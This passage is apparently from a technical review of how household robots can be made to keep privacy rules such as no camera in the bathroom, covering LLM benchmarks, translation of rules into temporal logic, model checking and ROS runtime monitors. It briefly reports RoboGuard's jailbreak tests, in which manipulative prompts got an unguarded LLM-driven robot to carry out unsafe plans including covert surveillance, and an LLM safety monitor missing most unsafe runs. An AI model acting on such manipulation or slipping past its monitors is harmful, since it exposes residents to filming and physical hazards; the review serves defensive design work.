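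Townsend and colleagues accept the objection in their 2022 paper. They offer a procedure for adding exceptions as people discover the need for them, rather than a complete list, which would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They would stop when further refinement no longer increases confidence in the rule. But people can feel confident only because they have run out of ideas, and Calinescu and colleagues still list a formal stopping criterion as an open problem. They add that if the people involved can't agree on a workable set of rules, cancelling the robot is a legitimate result.

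An incomplete list of exceptions matters less if the default is the safer mistake, because the robot follows the default in any case nobody foresaw. The camera should default to "off", because a recording can't be undone. The voice call should default to "call", because a needless call takes only a few minutes, while failing to call may result in a death. R3 also defaulted to "call", but its exception was so broad that silence counted as a refusal.

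## Language models as interpreters of household privacy rules

Nearly all residents will say "don't film me in the bathroom" rather than write G((*bath* ∧ ¬*permit*) → ¬*cam*). A language model can apply that spoken rule in two ways. As a judge, the model receives the sentence as an instruction and decides from moment to moment what the robot should do. As a translator, it turns the sentence into a formula, and ordinary software checks the robot's plans against that formula. A judge can handle unforeseen situations, but no one can check its decisions in advance.

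### Judging privacy while acting

Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, tested the judgement of 16 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. Their benchmark, EAPrivacy, has more than 400 text-only scenarios that list the objects in a room and describe what the robot sees and hears.

In some scenarios, the right action depends on who is present. For example, cleaning an office is fine when it is empty but not during a private meeting. The models had to pick the best of three actions that five people had rated beforehand, so random guessing would score 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 59%, and GPT-5 scored 41% at its highest reasoning setting.

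In other scenarios, the robot notices someone hiding a private item, such as a surprise present on a desk, and then receives an order to move everything on the desk. Shen and colleagues had the models choose from three actions, one of which disturbed the item, and, in a separate test, write their own plan.

| Model | Chose an acceptable action | Own plan violated privacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 100% | 78% |
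| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62% | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 66% | 98% |

GPT-5 always recognised an acceptable action when shown one but seldom generated one itself. Poor planning, rather than poor handling of privacy, may explain some of this gap, because most models' plans also completed almost none of the task.

The models also had trouble with the word "sensitive". When asked to list the sensitive objects in a room, 14 of the 16 tended to name dangerous or fragile things, such as a knife or a glass cup. A robot told not to film anything sensitive might therefore avoid filming a knife but still film a passport.

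In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the text with images, video and sound from simulated homes, offices and other places, and tested 12 vision-language models. Qwen3.5 chose the best action for the social situation in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 64%. Nine out of ten models had a robot talk to the resident while delivering water, even if the resident was on the phone.

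This study again used a hidden item, but added a video of someone hiding it and a conversation about keeping it private. The models had to select only the two harmless actions out of three. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 51% of cases and no other model in more than 30%, compared with 14% for random choice. The study gives no score for GPT-5.4 on this test. Several models, including Gemini 3 Flash, selected all three actions more than half the time, carrying out the order as if they had not seen the video.

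Wang and colleagues also found that models often missed a private document on a cluttered desk, but that most detected about 80% of such items if they could ask for closer views. This remedy is awkward for privacy because the robot would have to take a sharp picture of a medical record before it could tell that the record was private.

### Newer models in a simulated household

These scores are already dated. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026 on 750 episodes from six simulated weeks of household life. Each model controlled a robot that could see the rooms, talk to residents and carry things, and the model received the household's rules and a record of earlier conversations. GPT-4o, which EAPrivacy also tested, passed 24.3% of the episodes. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 82.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 80.3%, Grok 4.7 77.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 76.0%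 and Gemini 4 Argon 75.9%. Kimi K3, the best model with downloadable weights, passed 69.3%.

LUDIUS measures general social conduct and has no separate score for privacy, but some of its cases come close to testing it. In one, the robot is on its way to clean the bathroom and sees someone inside. It passes if it stops before the door and then waits or turns back. In another, the household requires the robot to knock and get permission before entering a closed private room, and a resident sends it to ask the person inside about dinner. The robot should knock, ask to come in and, if refused, ask about dinner from the doorway, and it fails if it does nothing.

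The bathroom case belongs to a group called "repair", in which the robot has to change course after a correction or a new observation. Averaged over the best model from each of six developers, the pass rate in this group was about 88%, one of the highest for any group. If the bathroom case is typical of the group, a robot that comes upon an occupied bathroom once a day will behave badly about once every eight days. The pass rate was lower, below 68%, in the group that includes keeping one resident's secret from another and telling a delivery person nothing about the household.

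A robot that passes the bathroom case still breaks the view rule, because it notices the person by looking into the bathroom. It could not have switched off its camera, because the simulator has commands for speaking, knocking, moving and operating household devices but none for the camera. LUDIUS therefore tests whether a robot is polite about what it sees but does not test whether it avoids seeing it.

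Kim and colleagues reversed the customs in 11 episodes, for example by telling the robot to serve children before elders. Seven leading models had passed 57 times in total under the original customs, and they passed again in 56 of those cases after the reversal. The models followed the household's stated rule even when it went against custom, so a household has good reason to state its rules explicitly rather than leave the robot to guess them.

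A second model could watch the first for violations, but it may not detect them reliably. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether recorded runs of a simulated household robot were safe from physical hazards, such as a candle near a towel. The model labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly, but in nearly 83% of the unsafe ones it either called the run safe or misidentified the unsafe part. Feedback from checking the same runs against temporal logic formulas improved the robot's safety rate by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the model's feedback.

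### Translating first

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of the two uses. In a simulated home, GPT-4 planned chores under up to five rules, such as "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom". When it received the rules in English along with the task, it followed them in 56% of runs. In the other system, GPT-4 translated each rule into LTL, an expert checked the formula, and software rejected any action that would violate it. This system followed the rules in every run.

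The 100% safety rate is less impressive than it seems, because the software got the exact location of everything from the simulator and rejected every forbidden action. The results without the expert are more informative. The safety rate fell to 84% for rules about the order of rooms and 94% for more varied household rules. Since nothing else had changed, mistranslation caused these drops of 16 and 6 points.

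A household has no expert to do this checking, and Yang and colleagues left a dialogue for untrained users to future work. Even an expert may be less reliable than was assumed in the experiment. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a formula can pass automated checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood LTL. *STL* (2023), short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic", concludes from tests with people that temporal logic specifications are not inherently readable and that experts overestimate how readable they are.

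### "Respect privacy" and a map

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system in which a language model works out detailed rules from three short ones: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, reads the rules, the list of commands that the robot understands and the current semantic map. It never sees the user's request, so nobody can talk it out of a rule that way.
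2. For each rule, the model reasons step by step and writes LTL constraints that name places and objects on the map. The software joins them into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.
3. A second language model has meanwhile planned the errand. The software turns φ_safe into an automaton and runs the plan through it, one command at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise the software rejects it and falls back on φ_safe.

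In the example flat, "respect privacy" might become G ¬*goto*(*bathroom*). A towel plan that contains the command *goto*(*bathroom*) would then fail in step 3.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that any plan the last step outputs satisfies φ_safe, whatever the second model proposes. The theorem covers only the constraints as written. If the first model omits the bathroom from φ_safe, a plan to film the resident in the shower satisfies the formula, and nothing in the software's output shows that a constraint is missing. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this limit and trace the failures in their experiments to missing or wrong constraints.

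The published design has several places where a bathroom could slip through:

- The robot's commands include driving somewhere and inspecting an object, but none switches the camera off. The model therefore can't write G(*bath* → ¬*cam*). It can only forbid the robot to go to the bathroom or to inspect the person in it.
- The constraints refer to commands and not to positions. *goto*(*bedroom*) takes the shortest path, so in a flat where that path leads through the bathroom, the robot could drive through it without violating G ¬*goto*(*bathroom*).
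- The model's instructions tell it not to infer much from a generic name such as "ground_1". A bathroom without a proper label may get no constraint at all.
- A constraint about a person appears only once the person is on the map. This is early enough to prevent a collision but too late to prevent filming.

The approach can still be useful despite these limitations, because an engineer could add a camera command and a constraint on positions, and a resident could label the bathroom by hand.

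When someone deliberately tried to make the robot misbehave, it carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and the guarded robot still completed all the harmless tasks. When asked plainly for the same unsafe behaviour, the robot complied in only 1.3% of cases even without RoboGuard, so a household where no one tries to manipulate the robot should expect a smaller benefit.

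Neither figure measures privacy alone. Covert surveillance was one of seven behaviours, and the others included collisions and blocked emergency exits. Each behaviour came in ten wordings and three kinds of surroundings, for a total of 210 trials, 30 of them about surveillance. A failure rate of 2.3% is about five trials, so the rate for surveillance could be anywhere from zero to one in six. A smaller test used only the rules about privacy and harm, with surveillance and collisions as the unsafe behaviours. Only one unsafe plan got through in that test and a companion test on a different set of rules combined.

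### How often the translation is right

Zhan and colleagues tested translation separately by giving models household safety rules in English, such as "when the stove is on, do not put paper next to it", and asking for LTL formulas. Software then checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that the same traces satisfy both. In a 2026 revision of the paper, GPT-5.5 gave an equivalent formula for 71.4% of the rules and Claude Opus 4.7 for 76.4%. Almost all of their errors were grammatically valid formulas with a different meaning from the reference.

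The results for four other models also separate prohibitions from rules about order, such as "if the oven is on, it must eventually be turned off".

| Model | All rules | Prohibitions | Rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 78.9% | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 50.2% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 36.7% | 99.3% |

Among the prohibitions, those with a condition were the hardest. "When the stove is on, no paper nearby" is harder to interpret than "Never put food on the floor" because the model must also identify the correct trigger and link it to the correct objects. The camera rule G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) has the same form as the stove rule, so models may have similar trouble with privacy rules, although Zhan and colleagues tested physical safety.

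Some of the mismatches may be reasonable readings of the rule. "Do not place the knife on the sofa" can mean that the robot must not put it there, or that no knife may ever be there, whoever left it. Comparison with a single reference formula counts one of these readings as an error.

The models that translate best are also too large to run on most robots. Of the smaller models in the test, Qwen3-14B translated 29.1% of the rules correctly and Llama 3.1-8B 1.2%. Using a large model usually means sending the rule to a company's servers, and a sentence such as "no camera while the nurse changes my dressing" is itself private. RoboGuard's model also needs the semantic map, which lists rooms and objects. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) avoids sending this information to a server by breaking the translation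 into questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A specialised classifier can answer them on the robot, and it also handled statements and temporal patterns that were not in its training data.

### One sentence, three formulas

Even a perfect translator can't recover what the resident left unsaid. For example, "Turn the camera off when I go to the bathroom" leaves open how long the camera must stay off. Let *enter* be true at the step when the resident goes in, *inside* at every step they spend there, and *allowed* when they say the camera may come back on. The operator W is the weak "until", which doesn't require that permission ever be given.

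| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Off at the moment I go in | G(*enter* → ¬*cam*) |
| Off for as long as I am in there | G(*inside* → ¬*cam*) |
| Off from then on, until I say otherwise | G(*enter* → (¬*cam* W *allowed*)) |

The top formula is the most literal, since "turn off" describes a single act. It is also nearly worthless, because it allows the robot to turn the camera back on a second later.

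Several tools deal with such ambiguity before the robot acts. *nl2spec* (2023) shows which part of the sentence became which part of the formula and lets the user edit the pieces. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps several candidate formulas, each with a score. *ClarifySTL* (2026) has a language model clarify the requirements with the user. Seeing three formulas instead of one doesn't help a resident who can't read LTL, but that resident can say whether they would mind a particular course of events.

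| Run | At the moment | As long as inside | Until I say otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The camera goes off as you enter and comes back on while you are in the shower | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| B. It stays off while you are inside and comes back on as you step into the hall in a towel | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| C. You call from the shower that it may come back on, and it does | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

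The robot reads out run B and asks whether that would be all right. If the resident says no, only "until I say otherwise" is left. If they say yes, that formula is too strict, and the robot asks about run A to choose between the other two. Two questions are enough here, and in general each well-chosen question eliminates at least one candidate.

Software can find these runs automatically by searching for one that satisfies one formula and violates the other. Zhan and colleagues used the same check to grade translations. If no such run exists, the formulas mean the same thing and the resident doesn't need to choose between them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops a framework for learning formulas through such questions. The framework can restrict its examples to runs that are possible in the environment. Without this restriction, the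 robot might ask about a day on which the resident enters the bathroom twice without leaving in between.

The question should come from a fixed template with slots for the rooms and times. If the language model that wrote the formula also described the run, it could make the same mistake in both, and the resident would approve a description that doesn't match the rule.

Elimination can only pick from the candidates the translator proposed. A resident may object to both B and C, perhaps because they don't trust the robot to hear them correctly over the shower. They need a rule that joins "as long as inside" and "until I say otherwise" with ∧, which was not among the candidates. The robot should therefore ask about C even after the resident rejects B and only one candidate remains.

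A harder problem arises when all the candidate formulas share an unwanted consequence. Here, all three switch the camera off when the resident goes to the bathroom, wherever the robot is. If it is unloading the dishwasher in the kitchen, it has to stop or continue without its camera. Questions that distinguish between the candidates won't reveal this problem, because all the candidates have it. The robot should therefore also describe one or two ordinary days under the chosen rule, including one on which it is in another room, so that the resident can object before the robot breaks anything.

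## Proving on a model that the robot keeps the rule

Once a resident has approved G(*bath* → ¬*cam*), an engineer has to check whether the robot's software satisfies it. A planner that deletes the forbidden state from its map complies with the rule on every errand it plans, but robots also have routines that run without the planner, such as one for a low battery. A model checker can examine the planner and these routines together.

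### A low battery in the bathroom

Suppose a small controller runs the towel errand. At each step, the robot performs the first action on this list whose condition is true:

1. If the battery is low and the camera is off, switch the camera on.
2. If the battery is low and the camera is on, drive one room closer to the charger, or wait if already there.
3. If the robot is in the hall with the towel and the camera is on, switch the camera off.
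4. If the errand is unfinished, drive to the next room on the route.
5. Otherwise, wait.

The first action is there because the robot needs its camera to find its dock, and the third is there to keep the bathroom rule.

A state now consists of the room, the camera setting, the stage of the errand (not fetched, fetched or delivered) and the battery level (fine or low), which gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60 states. The controller determines what the robot does next, but a good battery may run low at any step, so every state with a good battery has two possible successors. The model leaves out recharging, so a low battery stays low and a state with a low battery has only one successor. The checker starts with the robot at its charger and a good battery. It lists every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, until no new ones appear. It reaches 16 of the 60 states, and in one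 of them the camera is on in the bathroom. It therefore returns the run that leads there, called a counterexample:

| Step | Room | Camera | Towel errand | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | living room | on | not fetched | fine |
| 1 | hall | on | not fetched | fine |
| 2 | kitchen | on | fetched | fine |
| 3 | hall | on | fetched | fine |
| 4 | hall | off | fetched | fine |
| 5 | bathroom | off | delivered | low |
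| 6 | bathroom | on | delivered | low |

Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. With a full battery the robot behaves correctly, and if the battery runs low in the hall, the robot goes home without entering the bathroom.

The obvious repair is to add "and the robot is not in the bathroom" to the first condition. The checker then finds no state that breaks the camera rule, but the robot now waits in the bathroom until its battery is flat, because none of the first four conditions is true. To catch this, the engineer needs a second formula, G(*low* → F *dock*), where *dock* means the robot is at its charger. A better repair puts a new action at the top of the original list: if the battery is low and the robot is in the bathroom, drive into the hall. Both formulas hold in every run. However, the model doesn't include the door or the camera's direction, so the checker can't determine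 whether the camera points into the bathroom when it turns on in the hall.

To check a formula with "eventually", the checker must do more than list the reachable states. It translates the formula's negation into an automaton and combines it with the model, just as a planner does with the formula itself. It then searches for a run that satisfies the negation. Such a run is a counterexample, and if none exists, every run of the model satisfies the formula.

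### The Care-O-bot studies

The most complete published checks of a home robot assistant are of Care-O-bot, which has one arm and a tray. The University of Hertfordshire keeps it in a furnished three-bedroom house. The robot's software chooses what to do from 31 default rules, each listing conditions and the actions to perform when they hold.

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, rewrote these rules in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together. Existing software translated the result for the model checker SPIN. They verified four properties:

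- If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the resident sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone is on the sofa with the television on, the robot eventually comes and asks whether to watch together.
- At 5 p.m., the robot registers that medicine is due.

All four held. Each check took between 20 and 31 seconds and at least 10 GB of memory.

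The modelled resident had only six options at a time, including doing nothing. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, made the resident more realistic in three stages. They used a log of one person living in the house, which had 59 sensors, for about four and a half days.

| Model of the resident | States | Time per property |
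|---|---|---|
| Six options | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 seconds |
| Replay of 21 hours of the log | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| Free choice among 26 activities | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 104 to 111 seconds |
| Free choice among 133 combinations of activities | 4.2 to 4.6 million | 848 to 872 seconds |

The replay stops at 21 hours because the full log exceeded SPIN's limits. The replay gives the checker little to search, but engineers can compare it with what the real robot did in the same hours. The last model allows for overlapping activities, such as sitting at the table, eating and taking medicine. The four properties held in every check.

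In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the rules by hand for another checker, NuSMV. They included the priorities among the robot's behaviours, which the 2014 model had left out, and let each sensor take any value at any moment, so the doorbell could now ring while the fridge door was open. They could no longer prove any of the properties from 2014, because a robot on its way to the kitchen might have to answer the door instead. Of the seven properties they tested, three held and four failed, as they had expected. This smaller model revealed more despite having only 130,593 reachable states, so the number of states is a poor measure of how thorough a check is. No check took longer than 12.3 seconds.

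Letting the model's sensors take any values also produces failures in unrealistic situations, such as a doorbell that never stops ringing. This is a problem for properties that say something eventually happens. For a prohibition like the camera rule, the check may be too strict, but a proof is still valid because a rule that holds for every possible sequence of sensor values also holds for the real ones.

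None of the properties in these studies concerned cameras or privacy. The log used to make the resident more realistic also intruded on the occupant's privacy, because it recorded to the second when they entered the bathroom and used the toilet.

A proof also stops applying when somebody changes the rules. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) automates the translation into NuSMV, which makes the check easier to repeat. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) examines the new behaviours that residents and carers teach the robot, some of which can never run because another behaviour overrides them. One behaviour overrides another if it has a higher priority and all its conditions are among the other's conditions. Suppose the robot already has the behaviour "in the bathroom, look for the towel rail" with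 priority 30. If someone adds "in the bathroom with a person present, switch the camera off" with priority 10, the robot will never perform the new behaviour.

Koay and colleagues decided against a model checker for this purpose because counterexamples are hard to explain to users. Their software compares the behaviours directly and warns the user. In a 20-person study, the warnings helped participants understand the problem. But this comparison would miss the low-battery fault, because the faulty action conflicts with the resident's demand rather than with another behaviour.

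### Checking a design against SLEEC rules

A manufacturer can also check a robot's design before the software exists. Engineers use the diagram language RoboChart to draw the robot's control software as state machines with time limits. A tool then translates the diagram into the timed notation that SLEEC-TK uses for the rules.

In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define when a design conforms to a rule. When the events that don't appear in the rule are removed from any run of the design, what remains must be a run that the rule allows, with the same order, timing and values for measures such as whether the user is undressed. The checker searches for a run that fails this test.

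Calinescu and colleagues give an example with R3, their rule that requires a call for emergency support within four minutes of a fall. The engineers' design mistakenly lets the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. In the counterexample, the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when it detects the fall. It abandons the ingredients after three minutes, then takes two more to establish that the person assents and to make the call. The call comes after five minutes, which breaks the rule, so the engineers have to let a fall interrupt the chore.

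Privacy rules can fail in the same way. Suppose a fallen resident lets the robot film in the bathroom and then withdraws consent. The robot's permission to film must end within one second. If the robot finishes its current recording first, it breaks the rule, even if it obeys every later instruction.

Getir Yaman and colleagues checked five rules against the design of a robot that helps people dress, and one failed. Under that rule, if the user abandons dressing, the robot must allow two minutes for an agreement to try again before it calls support. But the design requires every support call to go through within one minute. In the counterexample, the user falls, dressing starts anyway, the robot begins a support call with the user's assent, and the user then abandons dressing. The robot can't complete the call within one minute and also wait two minutes before calling.

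A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, so the repair relaxed it. This seems the wrong choice, since someone who has fallen would wait longer for help just because they stopped getting dressed. The rule on falls, as the paper prints it, also requires the call within a minute, so the relaxed design would break that rule instead. It would be better to split the support call into two events, as with the calls about falls and fires.

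The design passed the curtain rule, which protects the user's privacy from the neighbours but not from the robot. The robot can also send video to a remote support operator, and none of the four rules the paper discusses in detail limits this. Checking those four rules took 863 seconds on a large server.

### Where the images can go

A model of rooms and camera settings contains no images, so it can't show whether a picture from the bathroom later leaves the flat. *HomePad* (Zavalyshyn, Duarte and Santos) presents a smart-home hub that checks an app for such flows before installing it. Developers must build each app from separate elements and declare every connection between them. Each element has a rule, written in the logic language Prolog, that states what kind of data it outputs for a given input. The homeowner lists forbidden flows, such as *flows(img(frame), tocloud)*, which means a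 raw camera image reaches the element that uploads data.

An example is a motion detector app for a bedroom. One version uploads a picture every second for a cloud service to compare. The hub traces the connections in the app, finds that it would upload raw images, and refuses to install it. The other version compares the pictures on the hub and uploads only a message that something moved, so the hub accepts it.

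The hub assumes that any element written by the app's developer may pass on everything it receives. It also isolates these elements and does not let them store data between inputs. Zavalyshyn and colleagues tested the check by adding malicious elements to two of their own apps. These elements sent raw camera images or sound to the cloud, and the hub detected them in both apps.

An engineer could label each of the robot's images with the room where it was taken, then use this method to check G ¬*sendbath*. This would not check whether the robot may take the image at all, which is covered by the check of the controller.

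The published Prolog rules miss a picture that an app compresses before uploading, because the uploaded data has the form *compress(img(frame))* and a search for *img(frame)* doesn't match it. The homeowner would have to forbid every form in which the picture is still recognisable. An element's rule may also misdescribe its code, and Zavalyshyn and colleagues hope that open-source developers will catch such errors. The hub's cautious treatment of developers' code also causes false alarms, since it would reject an app whose own code receives a picture and uploads only the number of people in it. The harmless-looking message about motion still reveals when someone is in the bedroom. The hub also cannot control a device that has its own internet connection, as many robots do.

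### A bathroom that the robot never enters

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the robot never enters the bathroom in the model, G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) holds, but so does G(*bath* → *cam*). Dixon and colleagues list the living room, television, sofa, table, kitchen and charger as example locations for their model. In a model with only these places, a bathroom rule would pass because the robot could never enter a bathroom. Getir Yaman and colleagues had to set aside eight of the 14 rules that experts wrote for the dressing robot because those rules involved abilities that the design lacked.

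The standard remedy is to check that the robot never enters the bathroom, G ¬*bath*, and to expect this check to fail, with a visit to the bathroom as the counterexample. A visit alone is not enough, because if the battery in the model could never run low, the robot would still enter the bathroom and the original controller would pass despite its fault. The engineer should therefore also expect G ¬(*bath* ∧ *low*) to fail. Another useful test is to put a known fault back into the controller and see whether the checker finds it.

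These tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. Winikoff (2019), in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, proposes a systematic way to find more situations, using a Care-O-bot scenario as an example. The engineer takes a broad principle, such as not harming the resident, asks how this particular robot could violate it, and divides the answers until each is specific enough to write in LTL. For the flat, the engineer might divide "a stranger sees the resident undressed" into filming in the bathroom, filming into it through the open door, filming during care in the bedroom, and giving a remote operator a live view.

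At each division, the engineer asks whether preventing all the listed cases would be enough. In Winikoff's example, food, drink and the right medicine don't guarantee good health, because a person also needs exercise and company. People have to judge this themselves, so the method makes gaps less likely but can't rule them out. Winikoff describes the method as an early sketch.

### The camera in the model and the camera on the robot

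In the model, *cam* is a variable that changes when the controller gives a command. On the real robot, the camera's driver may crash and leave the sensor running, or another program may switch the camera on. Webster and colleagues make this limit explicit by writing their formulas in terms of what the robot "believes", and they assume that its sensors are always right. A similar proof for the flat would show only that whenever the software registers "bathroom", it also registers "camera off".

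Engineers can narrow the gap by automating the translation between the model and the control software. CRutoN generates the model from the robot's own rules, and RoboChart's tools can generate code from a design that has passed its checks. Both keep the model and the software consistent, but neither covers the camera's driver or hardware.

The rest requires testing, and Webster and colleagues planned to combine their proofs with simulations and experiments in the house. An engineer could measure whether the camera's sensor draws power during 300 towel errands and compare the result with *cam* at every step. If there is no mismatch, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of errands have a mismatch. At 1%, a robot that runs two errands a day would still have a mismatch on about seven errands a year.

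### Learned components

The researchers could translate Care-O-bot's rules because each rule is a short list of conditions. A neural network that turns camera images into movements has no such list, and a checker can rarely search everything the network might do.

Engineers usually avoid having to prove anything about the network by placing a small program between it and the robot's hardware. They assume that the network may give any command at any time, much as HomePad does with developers' code. The program rejects commands to switch the camera on in the bathroom or to enter the bathroom with the camera on. In the model with five rooms and two camera settings, the checker then reaches nine of the ten states, all except the bathroom with the camera on, so the camera rule holds in this model whatever the network does.

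If the model allows the network to do anything, the engineer can't prove that the towel arrives, because the robot may drive in circles. The proof that the robot keeps the rule also fails if the small program gets the room from a network. That network may output "hall" in the bathroom, and the checker will return that run as a counterexample. The engineer must then either assume that the output is right or get the room from another source, such as a laser scanner and a map whose labels the resident has confirmed.

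Calinescu and colleagues recommend training the robot on examples of allowed and forbidden behaviour and adding guardrails that constrain it while it runs. Training may make violations rarer, but only the guardrails can be part of a proof that the robot keeps the rule. The proof is about a model, so it applies to the robot only if the robot's guardrails work as they do in the model.

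## Enforcing the rule on the running robot

A runtime monitor can enforce G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) on the robot as long as the monitor receives commands before they take effect. Many research and industrial robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), whose current version is ROS 2. ROS is a framework in which separate programs, such as a planner, a navigation program and a camera driver, exchange messages. An engineer can therefore put a monitor between two programs without changing either.

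### One command through the monitor

ROS 2 programs communicate in three ways. A topic is a stream of messages, such as camera images. A service is a request with a single reply. An action is a task that takes time, such as driving to the bathroom. To start the drive, the planner sends a goal to the navigation program, which accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. The planner can cancel the goal before the robot arrives.

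ROSMonitoring, a tool that generates monitors for ROS, used to handle only topics and services. In November 2026, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended it to actions. One of their rules lets a robot start driving only if its arm is folded or in a carrying position. A rule for the bathroom can have the same form:

G(*enterbath* → ¬*cam*),

where *enterbath* is true when a program requests a drive that ends in the bathroom. Suppose the robot is in the hall with the towel and its camera is on.

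1. The planner sends the goal "drive to the towel rail". The engineer has redirected the connection, so the goal goes to the monitor instead of the navigation program.
2. The monitor passes the request to a separate program, the oracle, which checks the formula. The oracle knows from earlier messages that the camera is on.
3. The oracle reports a violation. The monitor does not forward the goal, and answers the planner with "accepted = false".
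4. The planner switches the camera off and sends the goal again. This time the oracle finds no violation, the monitor forwards the goal and the robot drives in.

The answer in step 3 is necessary because a planner whose request simply disappeared would keep waiting for a reply.

The monitor also checks the navigation program's reply. If the camera has come on in the meantime, the monitor cancels the goal and notifies the planner that the goal was refused. During the drive, the monitor checks again at each progress report and tries to cancel the trip if it finds a violation.

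It is better to stop the camera from coming on at all, which takes a second rule:

G(*camrequest* → ¬(*bathtrip* ∨ *bath*)).

Here *camrequest* means a program sends a request to switch the camera on, and *bathtrip* means the robot is on its way to the bathroom. The rule also includes *bath* because the trip ends when the robot arrives, and the low-battery routine could otherwise switch the camera on there.

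Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested their monitor on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. In one test, the robot carried a box, and after two metres another program sent a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box without the monitor, but kept its gripper shut and drove on when the monitor was running. The rule about the arm's position, which is the closest to the bathroom rule, came up only in trips that the rule allowed, so the experiments never showed the monitor preventing the robot from setting off.

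### Delay and gaps

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay by running about 8.4 million very short tasks, half of them with the monitor. With one pair of programs, the monitor added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per task. Across all set-ups, the median delay was 5.45 milliseconds for the tasks with the fewest messages and 16.8 milliseconds for those with the most. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 8 millimetres in 16.8 milliseconds, so the monitor would hardly slow a home robot.

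The test left out two possible sources of delay. The oracle approved everything without evaluating a formula, and the tasks ran one at a time. All checks share one connection, so simultaneous tasks may have to queue.

The gaps in coverage matter more than the delay:

- The monitor checks only the connections that the engineer redirected. A docking routine that sends commands straight to the wheels bypasses it, and so could a program under an intruder's control.
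- *enterbath* depends on the destination, so, like RoboGuard's constraints on commands, it misses a drive through the bathroom to another room. The monitor must also check the robot's position during the drive.
- *cam* is only as reliable as its source. The last command sent to the camera is not enough, because the driver may have crashed.

### Correcting a violation or preventing it

If a monitor reacts only once the robot is in the bathroom with its camera on, it can report the violation correctly, but the robot has already captured an image. The monitor can delete the image, but it can't undo the capture or recall a copy that has left the robot.

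This limits what residents can expect from the system that De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built to enforce SLEEC rules, described in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (April 2026). The system has three parts. The Monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". The Enforcer runs the rules as an executable model to determine what the robot must do. The Executor translates this into tasks, which override the robot's existing plan. An engineer can replace the rules while the robot is running.

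De Sanctis and colleagues group the robot's possible situations into regions. When a rule's condition comes true, the robot enters an "ethics-critical" region, and the required action brings it back out. This works when a patient has stopped exercising, because a short delay does no harm. In their tests, the robot received its instruction an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the condition changed. NEO's cameras run at 90 frames a second, according to 1X's product page, so they could capture nearly seven frames in that time.

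The same system can prevent a violation if a request triggers the rule. Under one of its rules, when someone asks for a patient's medical data and the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised, the robot refuses and explains why, so no data leaves the robot. A bathroom rule should likewise be triggered by the request to enter.

The example robot follows nine rules as it helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and diet. Four academic computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules in individual interviews. No patient, nurse or lawyer took part. The reviewers generally found the rules correct, suggested clearer wording and helped add a rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or just follows the law.

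The final rules, as printed in the paper, still seem to contain a mistake. When a patient who cares about privacy is ready to train but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. But under the last exception, it does nothing if "permission was not asked", so it never asks and the session never starts. The exception should presumably apply once permission *has* been asked.

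The main test would not have caught this. De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions, and the system gave the expected instruction in all of them. However, the expected instructions came from the same rules, so the test shows only that the software follows the rules, not that they are sensible. The test included a small wheeled robot, but its sensor readings and actions were simulated, and the enforcement software ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi.

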